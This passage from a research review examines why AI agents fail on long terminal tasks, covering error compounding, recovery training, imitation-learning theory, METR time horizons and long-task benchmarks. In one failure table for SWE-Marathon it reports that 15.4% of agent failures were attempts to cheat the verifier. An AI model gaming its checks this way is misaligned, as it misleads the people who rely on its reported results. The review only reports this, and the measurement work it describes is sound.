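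The length of the feedback chain also depends more on the teacher than the total number of turns does. On the same 100 tasks, the chain averaged 19.2 turns with GLM-5.2 and 30.3 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a 58% difference, while the total number of turns differed by only 16%. Chain length therefore seems to reflect how the teacher works at least as much as what the task requires.

### Difficulty and context length

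A long task need not be difficult at any point. Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of words, each paired with a number. At every turn they named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. The researchers can make the task as long as they like, and each total depends on the one before, but no step becomes harder to understand. Conversely, an expert might spend a week finding a flaw in an encryption routine that can be fixed by changing one line.

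Human working time doesn't distinguish between these cases, and METR describes it as a measure of difficulty. It still gives some indication of dependence because METR excludes work that people could easily divide up. METR's typical example of a task lasting several hours is debugging a complex system in which each fix reveals new problems.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) point out in *The Horizon Gap* that context length, the amount of text a model can take in at once, is a property of the model, while the horizon is a property of the task. A command that prints a huge log can fill the context in one turn, and a task of several hundred turns can fit into a small context if the harness replaces older turns with a summary. In Zou and colleagues' tests, Terminus-2 began to summarise when about half of the 262,144-token context was full.

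After a summary, the agent no longer acts on the full history, so how long it needs each fact matters. *Compiling and Benchmarking Task-State Horizons for Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that control real or simulated bodies, measures how many steps pass between learning a fact and the last decision that depends on it. On the git server, if the summary omits that the agent started nginx by hand, the agent has to work out from scratch why the page fails to load after a restart.

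## How errors accumulate over a long task and what recovery is worth

A small chance of error at each step adds up to a large chance of failure over a long task, unless the agent can correct its errors. This is the main theoretical reason to think that long tasks depend on decisions that short datasets leave out.

### Success over many steps

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, and a single wrong step ruins the task. Suppose also that the steps are independent, so an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p$ multiplied by itself $n$ times:

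$$P(\text{success}) = p^n$$

Setting this equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length at which the agent succeeds half the time:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln p}$$

With $p = 0.99$ this is about 69 steps, and with $p = 0.999$ it is about 693. This gain of less than one percentage point would barely change the score on a benchmark of single commands, but it makes the feasible task ten times longer. Sinha and colleagues derive the same formula and conclude that short benchmarks can make progress look slower than it is.

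Defenders of short training data can also cite the formula. If accuracy at each step is all that matters, a developer could train an agent on single commands to help it finish longer tasks.

### What recovery adds

In a terminal, a wrong command is often not final. Let $e$ be the chance of an error at each step and $r$ the chance that the agent later corrects it. A step then does lasting damage with probability $e(1-r)$, and the formula becomes:

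$$P(\text{success}) = \bigl(1 - e(1-r)\bigr)^n$$

The table shows the results for an error rate of 5%.

| Recovery rate $r$ | Success over 5 steps | Success over 50 steps | Length at 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 0.5 | 88% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 0.8 | 95% | 61% | 69 steps |
| 0.9 | 98% | 78% | 138 steps |

An agent that never recovers from its errors succeeds about three times in four on a five-step task. Over fifty steps it nearly always fails, while an agent that corrects four errors in five usually succeeds. Short tasks therefore provide little training signal for recovery.

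When errors are rare, halving the error rate has almost the same effect as halving the share of errors that go uncorrected. Drilling an agent on single commands and teaching it to repair its mistakes can both lengthen the tasks it can finish.

This version of the formula still assumes that errors are independent, that recovery takes no extra turns, and that recovery is equally likely for every error. Terminal work breaks all three assumptions. One bad setting can make ten later commands fail, so errors cluster. Repairs require extra turns, in which the agent can make new errors. If the agent deletes the only copy of a file, the recovery probability $r$ is zero for that error. The formula is best read as a guide to how the quantities interact, although researchers have also fitted the constant failure rate it implies to benchmark results.

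### How often agents recover

In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) recorded 1,403 errors by agents that operate websites and desktop programs. Without outside help, the agents corrected 54.8% of their errors on desktop tasks and 32.8% on web tasks. On desktop tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet corrected 45.6% of its errors, and the newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 65.9%. Successful recoveries typically took only two or three steps.

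The formula is too simple because it treats an uncorrected error as fatal and a corrected one as harmless. In the same data, agents that corrected none of their errors still completed 20.6% of their tasks, and agents that corrected all of them completed only 60.0%. Some errors don't affect the result, and some attempts fail for other reasons, such as a lack of knowledge or time. Agents that corrected only some of their errors completed 18.0%, no better than those that corrected none, which fits the idea that one remaining error is often enough to make a task fail.

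Recovery also depends heavily on how clearly the machine reports the problem. *LH-Bench* (2026) includes 590 errors that Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI made while turning website designs into code, of which the agents corrected 70.3%. They corrected more than 85% of syntax, type and build errors, where the message usually identifies the fault, but only 17% of errors with ambiguous signs of a configuration problem. With a 5% error rate and 50 steps, the formula gives a success rate of about 69% at 85% recovery and about 12% at 17% recovery.

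Bug-fixing datasets mostly offer practice in the easier kind of recovery, because the agent can see from a failing test or a compiler message that something is wrong. On the git server from the earlier example, a hook that isn't executable produces only a hint, and the visible symptom is an old web page. An agent could become good at recovering from clearly reported errors and remain poor at recovering from ones like this.

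*Failure as a Process* (2026) examines coding agents on the command line. In 71% of successful runs, the agent recovered from at least one error. Before recovery became impossible, the agent responded to at least one error signal in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones. These results are the most direct support for the premise that long tasks depend on recovery, but they are correlational, and the failed runs may have involved harder tasks with less readable errors.

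### Why imitation can make errors multiply

So far the error rate has been treated as constant, but it may rise during a task for an agent that learned by imitation. Once the agent makes a mistake that its teacher wouldn't have made, it sees outputs unlike those in its training data, and further mistakes become more likely. This mismatch is known as exposure bias.

Ross and Bagnell put a number on the problem in a 2010 theorem, which Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate. Suppose the student disagrees with the teacher on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the steps in the teacher's own trajectories, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Over $T$ steps, the student's expected total cost $J(\hat\pi)$ and the teacher's cost $J(\pi^*)$ satisfy:

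$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\varepsilon$$

The error can grow with the square of $T$ because the student has $T$ chances to leave the teacher's path, and once it has left, it may do badly on every remaining step, up to $T$ of them.

In some problems, mistakes do grow faster than the length of the task. Ross and colleagues cite an example in which a model predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one, with a 1% error rate when it sees the correct previous item. When it must rely on its own previous answer instead, their formula gives about 9 expected mistakes in 50 steps and 29 in 100. A constant 1% error rate would give 0.5 and 1.

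The quadratic growth applies to the number of bad steps, but a terminal task is graded pass or fail once, at the end. An agent that leaves the teacher's path can fail at most that one task, so the same argument limits the extra chance of failure to $T\varepsilon$. This agrees with the compounding formula, since $1-(1-\varepsilon)^T$ is never larger than $T\varepsilon$. The theorem does not imply that doubling the length of a terminal task quadruples the failure rate.

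### Training on the student's own states

Ross and colleagues proposed an algorithm called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, to reduce exposure bias:

1. Train the student on the teacher's trajectories.
2. Let the student act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher what it would do in each of those states, and add the answers to the dataset.
4. Retrain the student on the whole dataset, and repeat from step 2.

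After a few rounds, the dataset contains the situations that the student's own mistakes produce and shows how the teacher recovers from them. The extra cost is roughly $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in states the student reaches, and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher takes over afterwards.

If the expert can repair any mistake within a few steps, $u$ is small and the cost grows linearly with $T$, but if some mistakes are beyond repair, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the guarantee again allows quadratic growth. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that, without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid this quadratic growth, even if it can question the expert during training.

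### When the length of the task drops out

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, reach a more favourable result for plain imitation. Earlier analyses counted the steps on which student and teacher disagree. Foster and his co-authors instead analyse the logarithmic loss, which is the loss that developers minimise in supervised fine-tuning. Suppose the teacher always does the same thing in the same situation, and the student trains on $n$ of its trajectories. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap in expected reward satisfies:

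$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

In this formula, $J$ stands for reward instead of cost. $R$ is the largest total reward a task can give, which is 1 when the task is graded pass or fail, and $|\Pi|$ is the number of different policies the student could learn. The formula doesn't include the number of steps.

The proof works with whole trajectories. Because the student and teacher share the same history until they first disagree, the probability that they ever disagree is the same whichever of them chooses the actions. Training with the logarithmic loss directly limits this probability, so the proof needs no extra term for what happens after the student departs from the teacher's actions.

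Foster and colleagues found, as predicted, that longer episodes didn't noticeably widen the gap between student and teacher in a simulated walking figure or in the Atari game BeamRider. The gap did grow with length in a third test, where the model had to close a string of open brackets in the right order. Longer strings needed a more complex policy, which corresponds to a larger $|\Pi|$ in the theory.

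Terminal agents meet two of the theorem's conditions. The pass-or-fail mark limits the total reward, and a language model uses the same weights at every turn, which keeps $|\Pi|$ from growing automatically with the number of steps. They may well break the others:

- **The student must be able to represent the teacher's policy.** Foster and his co-authors ensured this by giving both the same network architecture. A student with 8 billion parameters may be unable to copy a far larger teacher. Under one common way of measuring that shortfall, the number of steps returns to the bound as a multiplier.
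- **The policy must not become more complex as tasks get longer.** Configuring a server is probably more like closing brackets than like walking, since the agent has to keep track of more unfinished business as it goes.
- **The teacher must be deterministic.** Language models usually sample their replies. For such teachers the error shrinks with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$, so halving it takes about four times as many trajectories. With pass-or-fail rewards, though, the length still drops out.
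- **The tasks must come from the same distribution in training and testing.** Terminal-Bench tasks differ from the training tasks, and the theorem has no term for that difference.

The result weakens the claim that imitation must fail on long tasks, but does not show that imitation works for terminal agents. It also suggests focusing less on task length and more on whether the student can copy the teacher at all.

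Foster and colleagues still expect training on the student's own states to help in some cases. They construct a two-step problem in which the teacher's first action is very hard to imitate, but any mistake is easy to correct at the second step. With DAgger, the student can learn the correction instead of the hard action, which it would have to learn if it had only recordings of the teacher. In a terminal, a student might be unable to reproduce the teacher's compact `sed` command but able to make a clumsy edit, run the configuration check and fix any errors it reports.

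### Models that see their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant using their running-total task, in which the model looks up one number per turn and adds it to the total. The model receives the plan and the facts it needs, so failures must come from carrying out the steps.

Qwen3 and Gemma3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters were tested without being allowed to reason before answering. Their first steps were nearly perfect, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that chance would have taken 69 turns to fall below 50%.

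Accuracy fell from turn to turn, possibly only because the context was getting longer. To test this, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors. They then measured accuracy at turn 100, counting the turn as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

Even when the history contained no errors, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone reduces accuracy somewhat. Accuracy fell further the more errors the history contained, an effect Sinha and his co-authors call self-conditioning. A language model has learned to continue text plausibly, and another error is a plausible continuation of a history full of them. Models with more than 200 billion parameters had almost no trouble with length when the history was correct, but errors in the history still made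 them less accurate.

With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models kept the same accuracy even when every earlier answer was wrong. The paper suggests this may be because reinforcement learning trains a model to solve the task instead of continuing the pattern, and because the model no longer sees its reasoning from earlier turns. Thinking also let models do far more in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not add more than six numbers when they had to answer directly. Among the reasoning models of 2025, GPT-5 managed 2,176 steps with at least 80% accuracy and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432.

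This immunity may not carry over to terminal work. Sinha and colleagues read the models' reasoning and found that it didn't refer back to earlier answers. This does no harm when only the last total matters, but a terminal agent has to consult its history to know what it has installed or changed. They also examined failed attempts on three agent benchmarks and judged that 20% to 48% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, resembled self-conditioning. Those figures are based on their own reading of error annotations, and they acknowledge that correctness is hard to judge in such tasks.

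Later evidence on agents is mixed. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) reports that small models tend to repeat a call they have just seen fail. Among stronger models, the most obvious form of the problem, loops of failed edits, has become rare. In *RepoLaunch* (2026), these loops account for less than 4% of coding agents' failures, compared with 23.4% for GPT-4 in an earlier study on a different benchmark.

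Removing mistakes from the history can improve accuracy, as it did in the running-total task when the model saw only its most recent turns. On a real machine, however, the effects of a mistake remain after its record is gone. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, froze agents at 319 points where they had saved a wrong value in a planning task, then altered the history and let GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue.

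The agent got 66% of upcoming entries right when given a note that identified the mistake and gave the correct value, compared with 51% when given an empty note of the same length. Rewriting the history as if the agent had saved the correct value, while leaving the wrong one in place, lowered the share from 50% to 44%. The limit of 24 steps, which most runs used up, may explain part of the difference. Still, a record of past errors can be worth keeping for an agent that changes the state of a machine, provided that the agent can respond to those errors appropriately.

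### TermiGen: adding errors to the training data

*TermiGen* (Zhu, Nie et al., 2026) aims to teach terminal agents to recover from errors. Strong teacher models rarely make the simple mistakes that small student models make, so *TermiGen* has the teacher make them on purpose.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the teacher. Before each step, a random draw decided whether it should try to advance the task or, with a probability of 20%, commit an error. The errors were of five types:

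- misreading the state of the machine or the data
- getting a command's syntax or format wrong
- assuming that a missing tool or service exists
- ignoring a requirement of the task
- finishing without checking the result.

A second agent, the critic, checked each planned step. It accepted only plausible errors that would produce informative feedback, such as a specific error message, and otherwise had the teacher try again. The command then ran in a real container. At the next step meant to be correct, the teacher had to diagnose the failure and repair it. Each draw was independent, so several errors could occur in a row, and some trajectories contain repairs of accumulated damage.

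The resulting 3,291 trajectories averaged 25.5 turns, which implies about five deliberate errors in each. Training on them raised Qwen2.5-Coder-32B from 4.5% to 31.3% on Terminal-Bench 1.0, and Qwen3-32B from 10.4% to 27.5%. These gains combine the effects of new tasks, a strong teacher and the injected errors.

To isolate the effect of injected errors, Zhu and colleagues trained one model on 800 trajectories that contained them and another on 800 ordinary trajectories from the same environments. The model trained with injected errors scored 25.0%, and the other scored 21.8%. The 3.2-point gap amounts to two or three of the benchmark's 80 tasks, and the full model's score varied by 1.8 points between runs, so the evidence that injecting errors helps is fairly weak.

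The ordinary trajectories also contained errors, which the teacher made by accident. In a sample of 50, about half of the accidental errors were missing checks, and invented tools and ignored requirements were rare. The experiment therefore compares frequent, varied errors with occasional, uniform ones, and an error-free baseline might have done worse.

Two further comparisons concern the quality of the feedback and of the attempts. When a language model invented the terminal's outputs instead of a container producing them, the score was 22.5%. About a quarter of a sample of those simulated trajectories contained false outputs, some of which blamed an error on the wrong cause. The other comparison varied how many failed attempts stayed in the data:

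| Attempts kept | Trajectories | Terminal-Bench 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Passed every test | 2,040 | 25.0% |
| Passed at least half | 2,696 | 26.3% |
| All | 3,291 | 31.3% |

Zhu and his co-authors suggest that failed attempts help because they come from harder tasks and still contain successful repairs. The larger dataset alone seems unlikely to explain the gain, since a model trained on the 2,040 successful trajectories scored no higher than one trained on the 800 in the previous experiment.

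### Is it the recovery that helps?

*What Makes Interaction Trajectories Effective for Training Terminal Agents?* gives reason to doubt that attempts with more errors make better training data. For about 1,100 hard tasks, the researchers compared the shortest and longest of DeepSeek-V3.2's successful attempts. The longest averaged 3.8 turns with errors and the shortest 2.7, but a 32-billion-parameter student scored 12.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 when trained on the longest and 13.9% when trained on the shortest.

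They also removed every trajectory in which the terminal printed an error message. This cut about four-fifths of the data, but the student's score fell only from 20.6% to 19.1%. The paper attributes the teacher's success to its habit of inspecting the machine before acting and checking afterwards. Neither test rules out a benefit from recovery, since the longest attempts may also contain more aimless work, and a mistake doesn't always produce an error message. But they show that more errors in a trajectory don't automatically make it better training data.

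Agents that operate desktop programs offer a cleaner comparison. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) trains the same model separately on two datasets built from the same workflows. One contains successful attempts from a clean start, and in the other each attempt begins with a faulty history that the teacher has to repair. On the benchmark MyPCBench, the model solved 9.2% of tasks within three tries before training, 13.8% after training on successes and 24.5% after training on recoveries. Here recovery data helped with ordinary tasks too, and much more than long successful trajectories did.

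The errors in such data may need to be realistic. In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) object that TermiGen's deliberate mistakes may differ from a student's own. They let the student, Qwen3.5-9B, attempt terminal tasks and saved the state of the machine after each failure. A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then took over. They told it only that the attempt had failed, so it had to find the cause. The training loss covers the teacher's repair but not the student's failed actions, so the student doesn't learn to repeat them.

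This resembles DAgger, except that the teacher steps in only after a whole attempt has failed. In a second stage, the model practises by reinforcement learning. It makes 16 separate repair attempts from one of its own failed states and learns from those that pass the verifier. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, Xie and colleagues report these scores:

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| None | 20.2% |
| SFT on recoveries | 25.8% |
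| Standard RL | 28.0% |
| RL with recovery practice | 34.8% |

The difference between the last two rows, about six tasks, is the best evidence that recovery practice helps with terminal work. The first gain is harder to interpret because the comparison includes no model trained on ordinary successes. Even the final model corrected at most 32% of its errors in each category except command misuse.

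Recovery examples don't have to be especially long. In 87.8% of the ReTerm examples, the teacher finished its repair within 32 turns, most commonly in 9 to 16. But each example needs a history in which something has already gone wrong, which a developer can create by breaking a machine on purpose or by waiting for a long task to fail.

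## How agents' success changes with the length of the task

Agents succeed less often on longer tasks, as the compounding formula predicts. This is the main observational support for the premise that long tasks depend on decisions that short datasets leave out. However, long tasks also tend to be harder and less familiar, and agents are more likely to run out of time on them, which weakens this support.

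### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon, the best-known measure of the decline, builds on the human working times described earlier. METR runs each AI agent six times on every task and fits a logistic curve to the results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve in this form:

$$\log\frac{p(t)}{1-p(t)} = \alpha - \beta\log_2 t$$

Here $p(t)$ is the agent's chance of solving a task that takes a person time $t$. The left side is the log-odds of success, which fall by $\beta$ each time $t$ doubles. The 50% horizon is the task length at which $p(t)$ equals 0.5 and the 80% horizon is the length at which it equals 0.8:

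$$t_{50} = 2^{\alpha/\beta}, \qquad t_{80} = 2^{(\alpha-1.39)/\beta}$$

The 80% horizon is always the shorter one. If $\beta$ were 0.7, for example, it would be about a quarter of the 50% horizon.

GPT-4 has a 50% horizon of about four minutes, and GPT-5, released in August 2025, reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026) reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. METR's latest update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026). Faisal (2026) reported in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

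The estimates have become less certain as the horizons have grown. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% confidence interval runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. According to its note on modelling assumptions (METR, 2026), about 230 tasks cover the range from one second to more than 20 hours, and none takes longer than 30 hours. Only 31 take eight hours or more, and when METR (2026) released the suite, it had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. The November update added longer tasks, but its full title describes capabilities as also "getting harder to measure".

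With so few long tasks, a handful of results can shift the whole fitted curve. *How to game the METR plot*, a critique of the original suite, gives the example of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which solved about 60% of the tasks that take people one to two hours. METR still put the model's 50% horizon at 59 minutes, because it solved none of the two-to-four-hour tasks and those failures lowered the fitted curve at shorter lengths too.

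### Is the failure rate constant?

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a very simple explanation of METR's results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an agent has the same chance of failing during each minute that a person would need for the task. The success rate then falls like the amount of a radioactive material, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life:

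$$p(t) = 2^{-t/t_{50}}$$

An agent with a half-life of one hour would solve half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. This is the compounding formula with task length measured in minutes of human work instead of steps.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A reanalysis of METR's data had added one parameter, $k$, which lets the failure rate change with the length of the task:

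$$p(t) = 2^{-(t/t_{50})^k}$$

With $k = 1$ the failure rate is constant, and with a smaller $k$ it falls as the task goes on. Every model had a $k$ significantly below 1, and most were close to 0.6. For people, $k$ was about 0.37. The table shows the success rates calculated from the formula.

| Task length, relative to the 50% horizon | Constant rate ($k=1$) | AI agents ($k=0.6$) | People ($k=0.37$) |
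|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| Ten times | 0.1% | 6% | 20% |

Agents therefore do better on very long tasks, and worse on very short ones, than they would if their failure rate were constant. Newer models fail less at every length, but $k$ has hardly changed over the years.

A falling failure rate across tasks doesn't show that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. METR's data record whether each attempt succeeded, and the curve compares different tasks. Suppose that, for some agent, half the tasks have a half-life of one hour and the other half sixteen hours. The agent would solve 73% of one-hour tasks. A single constant failure rate would then imply 28% for four-hour tasks, but the agent would solve 45%, because most of its successes would come from the easier half. The failure rate within each task stays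 constant throughout. The data are therefore compatible even with Sinha and colleagues' finding that errors become more frequent during an attempt.

Estimates of the horizon at high reliability also depend heavily on the choice of curve. Ord's new curve and METR's logistic curve fit the data about equally well, but the 99% horizon on Ord's is one-twentieth as long. Ord calls such horizons deeply uncertain, although a lot of useful work needs that level of reliability.

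### Three benchmarks of long tasks

METR's suite includes many short tasks. Other researchers have built benchmarks from long tasks alone, which makes it easier to study how attempts fail.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) contains 46 tasks in nine categories, including software engineering, scientific computing, interactive games and the reproduction of published experiments. In many tasks, the agent has to find and repair faults that the researchers deliberately put into a project, such as a program for detecting extreme events in climate data. The agent can run simple public checks, but most of the credit depends on hidden tests with harder inputs, such as files with missing values or renamed fields.

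The benchmark gives partial credit. The verifier scores each subtask $k$ between 0 and 1 and takes a weighted average:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $r_k$ is the score for subtask $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Li and colleagues count a task as solved if $R$ is at least 0.95. They tested 17 models with a 90-minute limit, using the Terminus-2 harness for all but one. The table shows the six highest-scoring models.

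| Model | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Minutes per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 28.3% | 197 | 74.9 | 8.9 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15.2% | 214 | 71.3 | 4.3 million |
| GPT-5.5 | 15.2% | 208 | 72.9 | 4.2 million |
| MiniMax M3 | 6.5% | 314 | 90.0 | 20.2 million |
| Kimi K2.7 Code | 6.5% | 183 | 85.4 | 8.5 million |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 6.5% | 321 | 83.6 | 14.5 million |
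| Average of all 17 | 6.4% | 239 | 88.9 | 9.8 million |

The average time is slightly misleading. One model, Hy3, averaged 176 minutes, nearly twice the stated limit, and the other sixteen averaged about 83.

Most failed attempts still completed part of the work. Of 782 attempts, 50 succeeded, 241 made almost no progress, and 491 earned partial credit, including 90 that scored at least 0.75. When Li and colleagues required a perfect score, Grok 4.5's success rate fell to 19.6% and ten of the models solved no tasks.

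*LongCLI-Bench* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has 20 tasks, selected from 958 computer science assignments and 50 real research and engineering workflows. The average task would take an expert more than 1,000 minutes (about 17 hours), compared with 207 minutes in Terminal-Bench 2.0. To solve a task, an agent has to meet every new requirement without breaking anything that worked before. The best agents, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, solved 16.7% of the tasks.

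The tasks in *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) are longer still, and would take an expert an estimated 40 to 400 hours. They include writing a C compiler in Rust, translating the server-management system Kubernetes into another programming language, and building a copy of the chat program Slack. Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and harness five times on each of the 20 tasks, with time limits of two to ten hours. An average attempt used 27.2 million tokens, and no combination solved more than 30% of the tasks.

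These scores are already partly out of date, because none of the three benchmarks included GPT-6 Astra. The records of how the attempts failed will probably stay useful for longer.

### How long attempts fail

#### Running out of time

Timeouts ended 79% of the 660 unsolved attempts that Li and colleagues break down for Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench. That total doesn't match their count of 50 successes in 782 attempts, which leaves 732 unsolved. Even if none of the missing 72 timed out, timeouts would still account for 71% of unsolved attempts.

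Most of these attempts were far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that agents can often carry out many correct steps but can't turn them into a finished result within the limit, and that this failure matters more than errors in single steps. They base this mainly on how the attempts ended, which they contrast with Terminal-Bench 2.0, where many failures came from ignoring the instructions or repeating steps. But they don't grade individual steps, so their claim that agents do many of them correctly is plausible but not measured. They also don't test whether the agents would have finished with more time.

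Timeouts are less common in SWE-Marathon, where the limits are more generous. Desai and colleagues had GPT-5.5 classify 526 failures:

| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| The submitted code didn't work | 41.6% |
| Timeout | 31.4% |
| Attempt to cheat the verifier | 15.4% |
| Stopping too early | 7.6% |
| Poor checking of its own work | 4.0% |

Agents waste some of their time repeating tool calls. With the Terminus-2 harness, 32% of calls exactly repeated an earlier call from the same attempt, and 63 of the 83 timeouts that Desai and colleagues examined occurred with that harness. Attempts with long runs of identical calls rarely succeeded. With Claude Code, the success rate fell from 41.9% for attempts with the shortest runs to 3.2% for those with the longest. Repetition could cause failure, but an agent already stuck for another reason would also repeat itself.

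#### Stopping too early

In Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench, 124 unsolved attempts ended because the agent decided to stop. Li and colleagues call 14 of these "false finishes", because the agent had scored at least 0.75 and apparently believed it was done. On one task, seven different models stopped at a score between 0.80 and 0.87 with about 20 minutes left. The agents may have checked their work badly, but the task may also contain a requirement that is unusually hard to notice, since seven models missed the same thing.

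Desai and colleagues report signs of weak checking in 524 of 526 agent failures. This does little to explain why the agents failed, since almost any agent that submits a wrong result has failed to catch the mistake.

#### Planning and feedback

LongCLI-Bench provides the most informative evidence because Feng and colleagues varied the help an agent received while keeping the model and tasks the same. In one condition, people gave the agent a plan without code. In another, the agent tried each task up to three times and saw the benchmark's test results between attempts.

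| Condition | GPT-5.3-Codex | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no help | 15.0% | 16.7% |
| Solved at least once in three separate attempts | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| Three rounds with test results | 40.0% | 55.0% |
| One attempt with a human plan | 41.7% | 58.3% |

The plan more than tripled the success rate of Claude Opus 4.6, and the average attempt took slightly less time. The test results helped almost as much, and far more than trying again. So the agents could write much of the code the tasks needed, but they often failed to choose a good order of work or to find the remaining errors on their own. Single commands leave out planning and verification, so this experiment supports the premise better than any of the falling success rates do.

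It doesn't isolate those skills completely. A person who understands the task can also use a plan to pass on knowledge of the software, such as which component needs to change. The tests supply information that the agent wouldn't have in ordinary work. With only 20 tasks, the exact sizes of the gains are uncertain.

Feng and colleagues also report that most attempts stall before completing 30% of a task. Their figures support this for the three open models and GPT-5.2-Codex, but for the other five agents, only 38% to 47% of attempts ended below 30%. Feng and colleagues interpret the low scores as failures early in the task, which would count against the idea that errors build up gradually. But the score measures how many requirements the agent had met by the end, so a late mistake could also produce a low score.

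### Long tasks are different in other ways

The tasks in long-task benchmarks are usually also hard, sometimes by design. Feng and colleagues had Codex attempt the candidate tasks and removed those it handled well. Li and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on theirs repeatedly and adjusted the tasks until they were challenging. Low scores on tasks chosen or adjusted this way don't show how much of the difficulty comes from length.

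METR didn't select its tasks in this way, so its suite gives a better view of how success changes with task length. Nguyen and Fithian refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes. They estimated each task's difficulty from which models solved it and fitted a flexible curve through the results.

Over the whole range of task lengths, the time a task takes a person predicts well how difficult it is for an AI agent. But between 2 and 30 minutes the curve is nearly flat, so a 30-minute task can be hardly any more difficult for an agent than a 2-minute one. According to Nguyen and Fithian, extending the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

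Tasks of the same length also differ greatly in how hard they are for agents. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such consistent results would be rarer if success depended only on length and each attempt were independent. In Nguyen and Fithian's data, 83% of the sets of repeated attempts by one model on one task had the same result every time, while the standard statistical model with independent attempts predicts about 60%. The outcome often depends more on something particular to the task, such as whether the model knows the software, than on the task's length.

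A comparison between benchmarks supports the same conclusion. With a horizon of 12 hours, Claude Opus 4.6 should solve roughly 40% of tasks that take 1,000 minutes under either Ord's old curve or his new one, but it solved 16.7% on LongCLI-Bench. This difference is imprecise because the interval around the 12 hours is wide and the average doesn't show how the tasks vary. How Feng and colleagues selected their tasks probably explains part of the gap.

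Outside software, the time a task takes a human can predict success even less well. Nguyen and Fithian cite earlier work in which it was a poor predictor for video understanding and for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, where goals or conditions are less tidy than in its own suite.

### What a controlled comparison would hold fixed

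An experiment that isolates the effect of task length would vary only the number of dependent steps. It would keep the difficulty of each step, the software, the harness and the strictness of the verifier the same, and would allow time in proportion to the work. Sinha and colleagues' running-total task meets most of these conditions for simple arithmetic. A terminal version could break one, two, four or eight parts of the git server from the earlier example, so that each fault becomes visible only after the previous one is repaired. The researchers would first confirm that the agent can repair each fault when it occurs alone.

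Desai and colleagues include another kind of partial control, which keeps the task the same by ranking the attempts at each task by the number of tokens used. The fifth of attempts with the fewest tokens succeeded 11.3% of the time, and the fifth with the most succeeded 8.3% of the time. But this compares the lengths of attempts rather than tasks, and it mixes agents with different habits. With the same model, the median number of tokens differed by a factor of up to twelve between harnesses. The difference in success is also small, and may arise because agents that fail keep going for longer.

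An agent's success could fall as tasks get longer because of its limited context or lack of knowledge, whatever data it was trained on. Even a perfect experiment on task length would therefore not show that training on short tasks causes the decline. Leaderboard results cannot show this either. *Marathoner* (2026) describes a 9-billion-parameter model, trained specifically for very long tasks, that beats Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Marathon, but the two models differ in far more than the length of the tasks in their training data.

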